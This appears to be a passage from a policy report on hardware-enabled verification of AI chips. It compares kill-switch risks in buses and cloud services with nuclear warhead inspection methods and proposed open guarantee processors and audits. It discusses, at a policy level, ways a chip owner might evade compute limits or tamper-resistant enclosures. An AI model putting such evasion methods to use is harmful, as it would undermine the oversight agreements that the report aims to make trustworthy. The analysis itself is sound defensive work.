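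Ruter kept its Chinese buses on the road. It said it would set stricter security requirements for future purchases, develop firewalls to keep control of the buses local, and work with the authorities on clearer rules. It also wanted to delay incoming updates so it could examine them before they reached a bus. In an emergency, it could take a bus offline by removing the SIM card, which carried all of the bus's outside connections.

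An owner of AI chips could use some of the same defences, such as putting its data centre servers behind a firewall and holding back firmware updates until its engineers have examined them. These measures would block a kill switch that needs an outside signal, but not offline licensing, which doesn't need one.

### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

A supplier can cut off a customer without secret access. On 18 July 2025, the European Union sanctioned the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy, which is about 49% owned by the Russian state oil company Rosneft. A few days later, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara, and employees lost access to their Outlook email and Teams accounts.

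Nayara sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court over the suspension of its services. It complained that it had paid in full for its licences and that Microsoft was keeping it from its own data. It also argued that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension, and that Microsoft had acted on its own interpretation of European sanctions. Microsoft restored the services by the end of the month, before the court ruled.

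Microsoft ran the service and controlled the accounts, so it did not have to break into anything. Nayara knew about this arrangement when it signed up. An inspection of Microsoft's source code, even with a perfect reproducible build, would have found nothing wrong. Nayara's protection depended on its contract, the courts and whether it could find another supplier.

The case also involved three jurisdictions, since an American company suspended an Indian customer after a European decision. A buyer of licensed chips would therefore have to consider other governments besides the one that holds the signing key, because the issuer might stop signing licences for fear of breaking another government's sanctions.

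An AI chip that a customer has bought and installed has so far been harder to cut off than an email account. Offline licensing would remove much of that difference. Nayara could switch to an Indian email provider while it waited for the court, but a data centre whose licences had run out could not replace thousands of advanced chips in a week.

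## Inspection equipment for nuclear warheads that both sides must trust

Britain could read Huawei's source code because the company wanted to keep its British customers. Rival states that agree to limit a weapon may reveal much less, and specialists in nuclear arms control have worked on this problem since the late 1980s. An inspector must confirm that a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead without learning the warhead's design. The two sides therefore need a measuring device that neither can secretly control.

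The state that owns the warhead, known as the host, must be sure that the inspection device does not leak secrets, for example through a hidden transmitter. The inspector must be sure that the device's results are accurate and that no hidden switch can force a favourable one. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, call the host's check certification and the inspector's check authentication.

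American treaties with the Soviet Union and Russia limited missiles and bombers, which largely avoided the need for warhead inspection equipment that both sides trust. A treaty to dismantle the warheads themselves, including those in storage, would require such equipment.

### A light that shows only pass or fail

Plutonium and highly enriched uranium give off gamma rays whose energy spectrum could reveal a warhead's composition, mass and shape. An information barrier is a combination of hardware, software and procedures that lets a detector record this spectrum but shows the inspector only a green light for a pass or a red light for a fail.

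The device can check the object for agreed attributes, such as a minimum share of plutonium-239. It can instead compare the object with a template, a measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps because the inspector picked it at random from a deployed missile. A stored template is certainly sensitive, and *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) notes that the attributes of real warheads may be too.

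A single light protects the host's secrets well but gives the inspector almost no way to check the result. If the host had wired the green light to a hidden switch, the inspector would see the same thing. The inspector has to trust the electronics, and the early designs made that hard. An American system for a joint project with Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency used five computers, and its successor ran a version of Windows XP. Kütt and Glaser concluded that thirty years of research had not produced a device that a host would allow near a real warhead and an inspector would believe.

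### Britain and Norway build one device together

In 2007, Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, began designing an information barrier together. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help other countries make nuclear weapons, so the partners used no secret weapon data. Their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes two prototypes, one built in each country from the same design. Each had a gamma-ray detector and a battery-powered electronic unit made from standard parts, so that either side could examine or swap a module. The unit deleted its data after showing the result. Inspectors still could not expect to examine the data-processing module after a measurement, though it was probably the module a dishonest host would most want to alter.

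The partners tested the prototypes in Norway in June 2009, with their roles reversed. Norway played "Torland", a nuclear power dismantling a bomb called Odin, and British experts played inspectors from "Luvania". A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the plutonium. The inspectors used the barrier four times, and it confirmed the material each time. They reported high confidence that the bomb had gone through the declared process. This result is better evidence for the procedures than for the device, because the host supplied all the equipment in the secure area and nobody authenticated it during the exercise.

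Keeping track of objects between measurements was also difficult. The inspectors marked their seals with glitter in glue, which forms a random pattern that is hard to copy, and later compared photographs to detect a swap. But some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the vehicles were almost impossible to seal. The inspectors also sometimes outnumbered the host's staff and could have taken measurements unsupervised.

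In December 2010 Norwegian inspectors visited a site at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), by Norway and the United Kingdom, reports that security concerns kept the hosts from discussing how the warhead container was built. The inspectors could not judge how well a detector would work on the container or whether the host could fool the measurement, and they left without a suitable plan for using a detector.

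The partners then adapted the barrier to real plutonium and tested it in 2012 at Dounreay in Scotland, on samples of hundreds of grams. They tested an improved version in 2014. They also wrote the software in both the programming language Ada and assembly code to see which would be easier to authenticate. Assembly code is close to the machine's own instructions and needs no compiler, the kind of program that caused so much trouble at Huawei, but it is harder to read.

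After eight years, Britain and Norway, though allies, still described their jointly designed device as a research tool that would be challenging to use in practice. They had published its method, so others could check it. In *Investigating the method of UK*, Reistad, Syed and colleagues (2019) found discrepancies in how the software analysed the gamma-ray spectrum and thought its designers had paid too little attention to background radiation. Publishing the method therefore helped researchers find mistakes that joint design had left in the device.

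Even a perfect barrier of this kind would prove only that the container held the right sort of plutonium, which might not be in a bomb. The partners did not solve what specialists call the initialisation problem, which is how to establish that the original object is a real warhead.

### Several identical copies and a random choice

Both sides want to be the last to examine the device in private. Researchers at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, proposed a way round this conflict. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, set out six steps:

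1. The two sides design the device together.
2. The host checks several identical copies for leaks.
3. The inspector picks one copy at random for the measurement and at least one more to take home. The two sides seal the rest as spares.
4. The inspector's engineers take the second copy apart in their own laboratory.
5. Both sides test the first copy at the host's site.
6. They use it on the warhead.

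The host cannot know in advance which copy of the device the inspector's engineers will take apart, and the inspector never has to open a copy that has measured a secret object.

The scheme works only if the two copies stay identical after the choice. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues warn in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* that this is especially hard when the measuring device is large and sits in the host's building, many miles from the border. The inspector must watch or seal the device from selection until the measurement. The joint test is also vulnerable because it may require kilograms of nuclear material, which the host owns. The researchers found it hard to imagine how anyone could put a sample in the device without the host knowing which sample it was. A host with that knowledge could make a rigged device give the right answer.

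A variant reverses the roles. The inspector supplies *n* copies, the host destroys all but two while checking them, and the two sides use the remaining pair interchangeably. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, put the probability of an undetected substitution at:

2 / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

For ten copies, the formula gives about a 2.2% chance that two copies altered by the inspector both survive. A single altered copy would survive with probability 2/*n*, or 20% for ten copies. The 2.2% figure therefore applies only if cheating requires both devices, perhaps because the host would notice if their results differed. An inspector who wanted to record a warhead's secrets might need only one altered device.

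### A 1970s processor and a circuit without one

Kütt and Glaser tried to make the electronics simple enough to understand completely. Their prototype uses an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s, whose 6502 processor has only 4,237 transistors. Enthusiasts have photographed the processor, worked out its whole circuit and rebuilt it from separate transistors. The processor's age is also reassuring, because nobody designing it in the 1970s could have planned a backdoor for a warhead detector that had not yet been conceived.

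The prototype records about 262,000 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes at a typical rate, and sorts them into 12 energy ranges. It then uses a simple statistical test to compare the totals with a template. The software takes up about 4,000 bytes. Kütt and Glaser made 150 measurements of a cobalt source that matched the template and 150 with a weak caesium source added, and the test scores clearly separated the two groups. The experiment used small laboratory sources, so it shows that an old computer can do the calculation, but not that it could recognise a warhead.

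Relying on old chips does not rule out a backdoor. Someone could hide a modern chip in an old casing, so Kütt and Glaser suggest X-raying the components or confirming when they were made. They also had to build two new circuit cards to connect the detector to the computer. They published the designs, but the cards' parts cannot be trusted on the basis of age.

Kowitt and colleagues went further and removed the processor. Their circuit has about 500 simple parts, such as resistors and transistors, that are large enough for inspectors to X-ray or test one by one. It works because uranium-235 absorbs neutrons of particular energies. Slower neutrons take longer to cross the two metres from the source to the detector, so a neutron's arrival time reveals its energy. The circuit counts only neutrons that arrive within agreed intervals and blocks the rest of the signal. Only 15 of its parts carry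 the full signal, which might contain secrets. A uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam helps hide the object's exact composition.

In the main test, the circuit distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium by six standard deviations, a difference that chance would almost never produce. Those data came from two days when the neutron source was stable. On another occasion, counts from identical set-ups varied by more than 15% within a day. Kowitt and colleagues have not yet tested plutonium, or fakes with the right material in the wrong shape. They also leave open how the parties would check the detector, its power supply and its cables, which are outside the simple circuit.

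### A neutron test that never records the design

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed a test that would never collect secret data. In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. The paper's version compares a suspect object with a trusted reference warhead by shining neutrons through both.

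The detectors are tubes of gel containing tiny droplets. A fast neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble, and the bubbles remain and add up. Suppose that 1,200 bubbles would form in one tube with nothing in the beam, but only 700 with the reference warhead in the way. The host secretly gives that tube 500 bubbles beforehand and does the same sum for every other position. The test then proceeds as follows:

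1. The host presents the objects and a preloaded set of tubes for each.
2. The inspector decides at random which set to use with which object.
3. The host exposes the objects to the beam while both sides monitor its strength.
4. The two sides count the bubbles.

If the objects match, every tube ends up with about 1,200 bubbles. The random variation is also the same as it would be with no object there, so the inspector learns nothing about the design.

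A cheating host could prepare one set of tubes to suit a fake, but this would work only if the inspector put that set behind the fake. With one reference and one suspect object, the inspector would do so half the time. Glaser (2015) told an audience at Los Alamos that the inspector's confidence would rise from 50% after one round to 95% after five.

In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) describe building a small version of their system with seven tubes and testing it on two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium instead of warheads. A matching arrangement gave counts consistent with chance. The test clearly detected three fakes, in which the team had swapped the two sides, added a steel cube or removed one. The result was less clear for a fourth fake, in which aluminium replaced one steel cube, because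 a genuine object would produce a deviation that large about 1.3% of the time. The team recommended a stricter threshold or repeated tests for such cases.

They also calculated the risk for larger groups. Let *n* be the number of objects, including one genuine reference, and let *β* be the chance that a mismatch between an object and its tubes goes unnoticed. If all the other objects are fakes, the host escapes detection in one round with a probability of at most:

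1/*n* + *β*(1 − 1/*n*)

With ten objects and a *β* of 10%, the host would escape 19% of the time. More rounds would reduce this.

The tubes contain no electronics that anyone could rig. The team used commercial software to count the bubbles in photographs but checked the results by eye on large prints, and suspicious governments could do the same.

Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia, another American weapons laboratory, reviewed the 2014 proposal in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*. They praised the inspector's last-minute choice, which they thought could be useful with other detectors too. But they noted that the test shows only that objects are alike, so a set of identical empty containers would pass. The inspector must therefore have a trusted reference warhead at every test and keep track of it between visits.

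They also found that an honest mistake could reveal secrets. If an object were slightly out of position, its edges would show up in the counts. If the beam failed to start, the inspector could work out the warhead's outline from the bubbles the host had added. According to R&D World, Sandia later developed CONFIDANTE, a device that does not need to be preloaded with secret data.

### What treaties have actually used

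None of these devices has yet been used on a warhead under a treaty. Kowitt and colleagues write that no state has even tried to confirm the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an arms control agreement with another state. New START, the American–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, allowed only simple neutron counters. An inspecting state that brought its own counters had to send them 30 days ahead. The host could partly dismantle them during an eight-hour examination with the inspectors present, and they stayed in a building under the host's control between uses. These rules favoured the host, but the counters revealed very little, so neither side had much to gain from rigging them.

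The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, a group of more than 25 states, is more hopeful about harder measurements. Its *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* concludes that information barriers and the right procedures should make monitored dismantlement possible, though tough challenges remain. Participants in an exercise reached that judgement, and no rival states have yet tested it on real weapons.

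### What carries over to AI chips

The owner of an AI chip is in much the same position as the host of a warhead inspection. The owner wants the enforcement feature to reveal nothing about the owner's work, while the other state wants a truthful report. But the owner also has to worry that a licensing feature can stop the chip, whereas a warhead detector cannot disable the warhead.

The yes-or-no answer also suits AI chips, and the proposal to let chips delay their location replies already uses it. Random selection would also be affordable, since a government that can buy thousands of chips can spare some to be destroyed. But taking a copy apart is useful only if the engineers can understand what they find, which is harder with an AI processor that has 50 billion transistors, about 12 million times as many as the 6502.

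Simple or old electronics could at most be used in a separate part beside the processor. That part might handle offline licensing, because a week-long licence leaves plenty of time for a slow signature check. It would be poorly suited to a timed location check, which needs a quick reply.

The neutron experiment was too coarse for inspecting chips, though its method might appeal to a chip designer that wants to keep its circuits secret. It distinguished two-inch blocks of metal, about a million times larger than the features on a modern chip. Even a much sharper version of the test would miss a backdoor that the designer had put in every copy.

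Custody is a different problem for AI chips than for warhead detectors. Inspectors need a detector for a few minutes at a time and can try to keep it sealed between visits. An AI chip runs continuously for years in its owner's building, so a foreign inspector could hardly watch it all the time. That should worry a state that fears the owner will tamper with the chip. A buyer who fears the designer is in a better position, because the designer cannot reach the circuits after delivery and could act only through firmware.

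MacArthur and colleagues expected most nuclear agreements to be reciprocal, which would discourage a host from abusing its position because it would soon be inspecting the other side's sites. Reciprocity offers much less protection for chips while one side designs nearly all the advanced ones and controls their supply. A treaty could let China inspect American data centres, but if the United States abused its control over China's chips, China could not threaten to retaliate in kind.

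## Open and jointly audited enforcement features for AI chips

Supporters of open enforcement features would keep the AI chip's design secret but seal the chip in a case with a security processor whose design is published. Experts from rival states could then examine the security processor together. Nuclear inspectors took a similar approach when they tried to avoid trusting a complicated processor by using a simple one. Other researchers would rather monitor the AI chip from outside, using equipment that both sides trust.

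### A security processor in a sealed case

ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, commissioned the most detailed design, which appeared in three linked reports in 2025. An August 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, had already outlined the idea. In the overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple propose adding a "guarantee processor" that checks how the owner uses the AI chip, and a tamper-resistant enclosure around both.

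The guarantee processor would sit between the AI chip and the rest of the data centre. It could sign claims about the chip's work without revealing the details. For instance, an owner could prove that training a model took fewer than an agreed number of operations without disclosing the actual number.

The most robust design in Petrie and Aarne's *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses an "interlock", a component that all data and instructions must pass through to reach the AI chip. The interlock would also encrypt whatever leaves the enclosure. Before a job starts, each guarantee processor gets a list of the chips it may send data to. It creates a random key and sends it, encrypted, only to those chips' guarantee processors, so the guarantee processors know which chips are working together. By a rough estimate, encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast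 links to neighbouring chips would take computing power equal to about 3% of the H100's.

An agreement might limit the number of operations used to train a model, and thousands of chips share that work. Each guarantee processor would therefore keep an operation count for every chip whose work could have influenced its own data. It would attach these counts to any data it sends, and the receiver would keep the higher count for each chip. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a single total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own 2,000 twice. Separate counts for A (2,000) and B (1,000) give the correct total of 3,000. A list covering a million chips would take up only about 30 megabytes.

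An owner might try to cheat by stopping just below the limit and reloading the partly trained model as new data. To prevent this, the guarantee processor could refuse large amounts of outside data unless an auditor had examined it, or could confirm that it had existed for, say, three months. If the limit were 10^26 operations, a model that needed 10^27 would take ten runs and more than two years of waiting.

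The enclosure is meant to stop the owner from bypassing these checks with physical tools. Its walls might contain a mesh of fine wires whose electrical properties change if someone cuts them. A tamper-evident enclosure would only leave traces for inspectors to find, while a tamper-responsive one would erase the chip's secret keys and might also destroy the AI chip, for example by discharging capacitors into it. Anyone who could trigger that response remotely would have a kill switch. The overview therefore keeps the sensors and the response separate from the guarantee processor, with no way to trigger them remotely, and auditors would need to check that separation carefully.

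The enclosure looks like the weakest part of the design. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably break into even the best enclosures available today. An enclosure for an AI chip must also let out up to 1,200 watts of heat. Opening it for repairs would undermine its security, and repairs are common in large clusters. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s stopped 466 times in 54 days, mostly because of hardware faults. Each enclosure might therefore need spare chips.

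### Rules that no single state can change

The guarantee processor's firmware contains the rules, so anyone who can replace it controls the system. Petrie and Aarne propose that the processor accept an update only if at least *k* of *n* named parties have signed it. The processor would compute a short digital fingerprint of the new firmware, check each signature against the public keys it holds, and count the valid signatures from different named parties. Replacing the firmware that counts the signatures would therefore also take *k* signatures, whereas in Petrie's earlier licensing scheme the designer alone could replace the firmware that counted the regulators' signatures.

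If an update needs *k* of *n* votes, a state can block it only by holding more than *n* − *k* votes. When seven votes out of ten are enough, the other states can outvote a state that has three, and could pass a rule that slows down only the chips that state uses. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) therefore expects major states to insist on a veto. In its basic scheme, every approving state or bloc must sign each new set of rules.

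Vetoes over firmware updates create a different risk. Each version would expire after perhaps three months, to keep everyone up to date. A state that had found a way around the rules on its own chips could then disable everyone else's chips by refusing to sign the next version. Aarne and Petrie would let a majority extend the current version, but with only three approvers, two could pressure the third by threatening to withhold the extension. If one signature were enough, a state could secretly extend an old version and keep using it after everyone had agreed to stricter rules. The devices that hold the signing keys might prevent this by numbering everything they sign, though Aarne and Petrie leave the details to later research.

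Two other options would directly reduce the power to shut chips down. The guarantee processor could report on the chip but never stop it, which the overview says would give states no new coercive power. Chips could also have a basic mode that nobody can revoke, so that a chip with expired firmware could still do small jobs. However, nobody could fix a security flaw in that mode without the owner's cooperation. States could add shared keys or mutual shutdown powers, but neither option needs them.

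A buyer who mainly fears a shutdown should prefer the reporting version, but that version would do less to restrain a state that decided to break the agreement openly.

### What OpenTitan and Caliptra publish

A guarantee processor could build on existing open designs such as OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust that Google has developed with outside contributors over the past seven years. In March, Google announced in *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) that Chromebooks with an OpenTitan chip made by Nuvoton were on sale.

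OpenTitan has published, by its own count, more than 446,000 lines of code for its circuits and their tests. The test equipment is also public, so outsiders can repeat the tests as well as read the design. Google's *OpenTitan RTL freeze* (2023) reported that the tests covered over 90% of the design.

But a finished chip also contains parts that the project doesn't publish. lowRISC, the non-profit company that manages OpenTitan, lists analogue circuits such as the source of randomness, the factory's memory and power circuits, and software from the chip's maker. These are typically commercial or closed. An unpublished source of randomness is a concern because Dual EC and Becker's altered Intel design both weakened random number generation.

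Some of the tools that turn a design into a factory layout are closed too. The *Open Se Cura* project produced parts of OpenTitan as a 16-nanometre chip, using open tools where they existed and closed tools for the other steps.

Caliptra, an open-source project of the industry group CHIPS Alliance, is a root of trust that designers can build into a larger data-centre chip. This puts it closer to the processor it is meant to protect, but the circuits around it are secret. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, point out that an open root of trust could be a decoy. Inspectors would have to confirm that the rest of the chip actually depends on it.

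A guarantee processor would also need to do much more than an ordinary security chip. Petrie and Aarne want it to be able to recheck the work of one of the 192 computing units in a Blackwell chip. One 192nd of an AI processor with 50 billion transistors is about 260 million transistors, which would be a lot to inspect. A processor that only checked licences could be far smaller.

### One joint audit from start to finish

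Suppose the United States and China agree to put the same guarantee processor beside each of a million AI chips. They could audit it as follows, combining measures suggested by Aarne and Petrie with some from Baker and colleagues.

1. *Design.* The two states publish the design and justify every choice in it, including the origin of each constant. Someone who wanted to slip in a weakness would have to defend it against the alternatives. A state whose experts could not follow the argument would still have to trust the other side's, as NIST trusted the NSA over Dual EC.
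2. *Compilation.* Each state turns the published design into a factory layout with the agreed tools, and they compare the results. Both must trust the makers of any closed tools and the suppliers of any closed circuits.
3. *Manufacture.* Staff from both states watch the factory, along with security cameras. An international body must authorise the machines before they can make any other design. A separate organisation tests the processors, and chance decides which laboratory tests which batch. The state that does not host the factory must trust the observers to notice a subtle change, and must trust that nobody has copied the chips' secret keys.
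4. *Sampling and imaging.* Inspectors choose one finished device in a thousand at random. They feed the devices unusual inputs, check that the tamper response works, and photograph the circuits of some of them layer by layer. Each state can use its own microscopes, but both must trust that the draw was fair.
5. *Signing.* Each state compiles the firmware from its published source code, confirms that both have the same file, and signs it. The processor rejects any file without both signatures. Each state must trust its own staff to protect its signing key.
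6. *Custody.* The devices travel in tamper-evident packaging, and chance decides which customer gets which device. After installation, inspectors make random visits to examine the seals and the record of when each device was switched off. The foreign state must trust the seals and cameras. The owner must trust the inspectors not to spy and the enclosure not to destroy a chip by mistake.

The fifth step depends on the fourth because a malicious start-up program in the processor's permanent memory could misreport what the processor was running. Inspectors would therefore have to read that memory directly while they had the sampled chips open.

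Destroying a sample of 1,000 devices would be affordable. At the $30,000 per device that Baker and colleagues use for the H100, it would cost $30 million, or 0.1% of the value of the order. If someone had rigged 1,000 of the million devices, the sample would have about a 63% chance of containing at least one. With 100 rigged devices, the chance would be under 10%.

Sampling therefore protects much better against a mass shutdown, which requires many rigged devices, than against the theft of an AI model, which might require only one.

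A gap also remains between the second step and the fourth. Puschner's team compared photographs of chips with their layout files, but inspectors here would also need to show that the layout does what the published source code describes. Baker and colleagues list matching a scanned chip to its source code as a problem that needs more research.

Once the hardware has passed, most firmware updates would require repeating only the fifth step. Frequent updates would therefore burden inspectors much less than they did the inspectors of Huawei's equipment, provided that the firmware stays small and both states can compile it reliably.

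### Checking from outside the chip

Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, doubt that security features inside AI chips will be strong enough for an agreement between rivals. Chip companies compete on speed and release dates, and better security can make chips slower and delay their release. One interviewee said that security researchers had broken every hardware security module they had got hold of, even though these devices are built to protect cryptographic keys. A flaw in the circuits can also be impossible to repair, and replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

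One alternative is a network monitor, a separate device that copies a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers. Inspectors would compare the sample with the traffic that the owner's declared work should produce. But manufacturers would have to redesign some of the networking hardware, much of which is proprietary, to give the monitor access to everything that AI chips send one another. A monitor farther from the chips would be easier to install but would have access to less of the traffic. If the traffic were encrypted, the owner would also have to share the key.

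Recomputation tests the owner's declaration more directly:

1. The owner declares a training run and keeps the code, the data and regular snapshots of the model.
2. The inspectors pick some stretches between snapshots at random.
3. A separate group of computers that both sides trust repeats those stretches.
4. The inspectors check whether the results roughly match the owner's next snapshot.

An owner might invent snapshots that would pass this test, so inspectors would need further tests for fakes. Recomputation also can't reveal work that the owner never declared. To detect such work, Baker and colleagues would add sensors that measure, for example, the chips' power use. If a job that should take 20 days kept the chips busy for 30, or used far more power than it needed, the owner would have to explain the difference.

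Both states would need to help secure the trusted computers. The inspecting state would supply, guard and operate them. The owner's state would control the surrounding room, search people as they left, block radio signals and limit how much data could leave. Each state would handle the risk that worries it most, much as the two sides do in warhead inspections.

If Chinese inspectors used Nvidia chips in this cluster to repeat American work, they would be trusting Nvidia again. They could ask the Americans to convert the code to run on Chinese chips, but the results might then match less closely. Simulating an Nvidia chip on other hardware would avoid that problem, but one interviewee estimated the computing overhead at around 10,000 times, which is too much for anything but tiny tests.

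For a state that fears a kill switch, a monitor that only observes the chip is clearly better than a processor that can stop it. The monitor could still contain a hidden transmitter or a means of sabotage, so both sides would have to audit it too. But it could be much simpler than a guarantee processor, and the owner could disconnect it in an emergency, though this would make the owner look guilty.

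Baker and colleagues also describe a compromise for licensing. A few of the owner's own chips would issue the licences, and foreign inspectors would monitor all communication with those chips. The inspectors would know about every licence but could not refuse one.

Outside checks are less precise, and an owner could hide a small job within the margin of error. They also cover only the data centres that inspectors know about. A smuggler would not install a monitor, so these checks cannot replace location verification in enforcing export controls. For an agreement between states, Baker and colleagues propose tracking chips from the factory onwards and checking random samples.

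### Cost, readiness and coverage

| Approach | What it can verify | Main costs | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that uses existing chip security | Which code and data the owner loaded | Little new hardware | Early versions exist, but a state with physical access could probably defeat them |
| Open guarantee processor and enclosure | Detailed claims about the chip's work, and it can also enforce rules | $10–100 million for development, then hardware for every chip or server | Two to four years if it fits existing equipment, longer if chipmakers must build it in |
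| Network monitors | Whether traffic fits the declared work | Perhaps one device per chip | The strongest versions need redesigned networking hardware |
| Power sensors and recomputation | Whether declared work is real and accounts for the chips' total use | Sensors for each chip or rack, and separate trusted computers | Needs more research, especially on detecting fakes |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that staff know about | Little equipment | Could start soon, but might miss a small, loyal group |

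The development cost in the table is Petrie and Aarne's estimate for a large project outside the chip companies. They don't estimate the cost per device, but they suggest that owners might tolerate an extra 1–2% of the cost of a data centre in ordinary circumstances, and about 5% if the law required the feature. They calculate that if chipmakers had to build it into new AI chips, those chips would take roughly four to eight years to displace the older ones in leading AI projects.

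The system was meant to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, which now looks out of reach. The prototype measures a chip's power use and is a long way from an interlock in a sealed case. Funding has also been modest. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants for flexible guarantees in 2024, and an expected $2–10 million for a wider range of hardware mechanisms in 2025. AI systems that write code and proofs may speed up software development and help check the design, but people will still need time to test enclosures and replace equipment in data centres.

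Less ambitious tools are further along. The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab use existing security features to produce signed records of a model's training. The UK AI Security Institute has tried similar features with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run safety tests without exposing either side's secrets. These trials are useful practice, but they rely on the kind of commercial hardware that Baker and colleagues expect skilled attackers to break.

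States could combine these approaches. Someone trying to fool both a power sensor and a guarantee processor would need a different method for each, and probably more accomplices who might reveal the scheme. Combining the two makes the most sense if they depend on different suppliers. If both relied on Nvidia's keys, the second check would add little for a state that distrusts Nvidia.

### The secret processor behind the open one

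An audit of the guarantee processor would not cover the AI chip beside it, whose design would stay secret. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose treating the AI chip as a black box. The guarantee processor would monitor the chip's inputs and outputs, and could repeat a random part of each calculation to check the result. It would also control where the chip's data may go, which should make it much harder for a hidden function to send out secrets.

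This addresses the fear of spying well but the fear of a kill switch less well. The guarantee processor might block an obvious shutdown message, but the designer could disguise the message as ordinary data, and a hidden timer would need no message. Even a perfect guarantee processor would therefore not have settled China's accusation about the H20, because it could show that the enforcement feature did only what its designer claimed, but not that the whole chip did.

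Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising place for outsiders to put a guarantee processor, because owners can replace the card without changing the AI chip. This version would be the easiest to add to existing equipment, but it would monitor less data than other versions. In one of Nvidia's large racks, for example, 72 chips exchange data over separate, faster links that bypass the network cards. A guarantee processor in the card could also try to read the AI chip's memory, but a skilled attacker might be able to fake the data it receives.

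Nvidia could reduce the problem by showing its design to foreign experts. Baker and colleagues suggest that disclosure might harm companies less than they fear, partly because thieves have reportedly already taken many leading chip designs. Nvidia would have good reason to disagree, since a rival can do more with a complete and current design than with stolen fragments.

### Whether publication helps attackers

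The Stack's *Commercial production of OpenTitan is a RISC-V landmark* reports that some developers think an open design does part of an attacker's work. OpenTitan's defenders reply by citing Kerckhoffs's principle, a long-standing rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

The case for openness is even stronger between states. Aarne and Petrie observe that the most dangerous attackers would be the participating governments, which would know the design anyway. Keeping the design from the public would mainly exclude independent researchers who might find mistakes. Those researchers seem to prefer open designs. One of Baker's interviewees described a hardware security laboratory that does 90% of its attack testing on open-source systems, because they are easier to study and their makers are more willing to fix them.

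The principle works less well for the enclosure, which has no equivalent of a secret key to keep it safe once an attacker knows where every sensor is. Petrie and Aarne note that attackers have more of an advantage in hardware security than in cryptography, and that makers of the best enclosures reveal little about how the enclosures work. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details and keeping others confidential. That might be sensible for a domestic regulator, but a foreign buyer would reasonably ask what the confidential part does. It may be safer to publish everything about the enclosure and rely on frequent inspections.

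### States that prefer their own chips

Chinese officials want to depend less on American technology, and an enforcement feature on an Nvidia chip would not help with that, even if it had no backdoor. An open design could be more attractive because it would not have to come with an Nvidia chip. Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to work with different makes of chip, so China could put the same one beside Huawei's chips. Chinese factories could also make a simple version, since a security chip does not need the most advanced technology.

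If the two sides could not agree on a single supplier, each could contribute a processor, and the device would work only when both processors produced the same output. A backdoor in one would then be of little use without a backdoor in the other. But either supplier could stop the chips by making its processor produce a different output, so there would be two possible kill switches instead of one. Using three processors and accepting the majority output would avoid this problem, if the two sides could find a third supplier they both trusted.

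Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's AI chips, which would give the builder a strong reason to make them hard to open. Aarne and Petrie would not extend this arrangement to guarantee processors, because the builder might hide a flaw in the licensing system and use it to restrict the other side's chips.

There are some signs of Chinese interest in the general aim. The overview of flexible guarantees opens with a statement that Chinese and Western scientists issued in Beijing in March 2024, calling for international coordination to avert a catastrophe from AI, though the passage does not endorse any particular hardware. Huawei has worked on confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it and is one of the technologies these proposals build on. An open design would also make it easier to do the independent checks that the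 Beijing researcher Wang Peng wanted from Nvidia.

American export policy could give other governments an incentive to accept audited features. The think tank IFP had earlier called for an end to H20 sales, but its *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* argues that verification could let the United States export AI chips widely while keeping detailed guarantees about their use. A government that wants the chips might accept an audited feature on those terms, but it might still refuse if it wants independence, because no audit would stop Washington from ending the exports.
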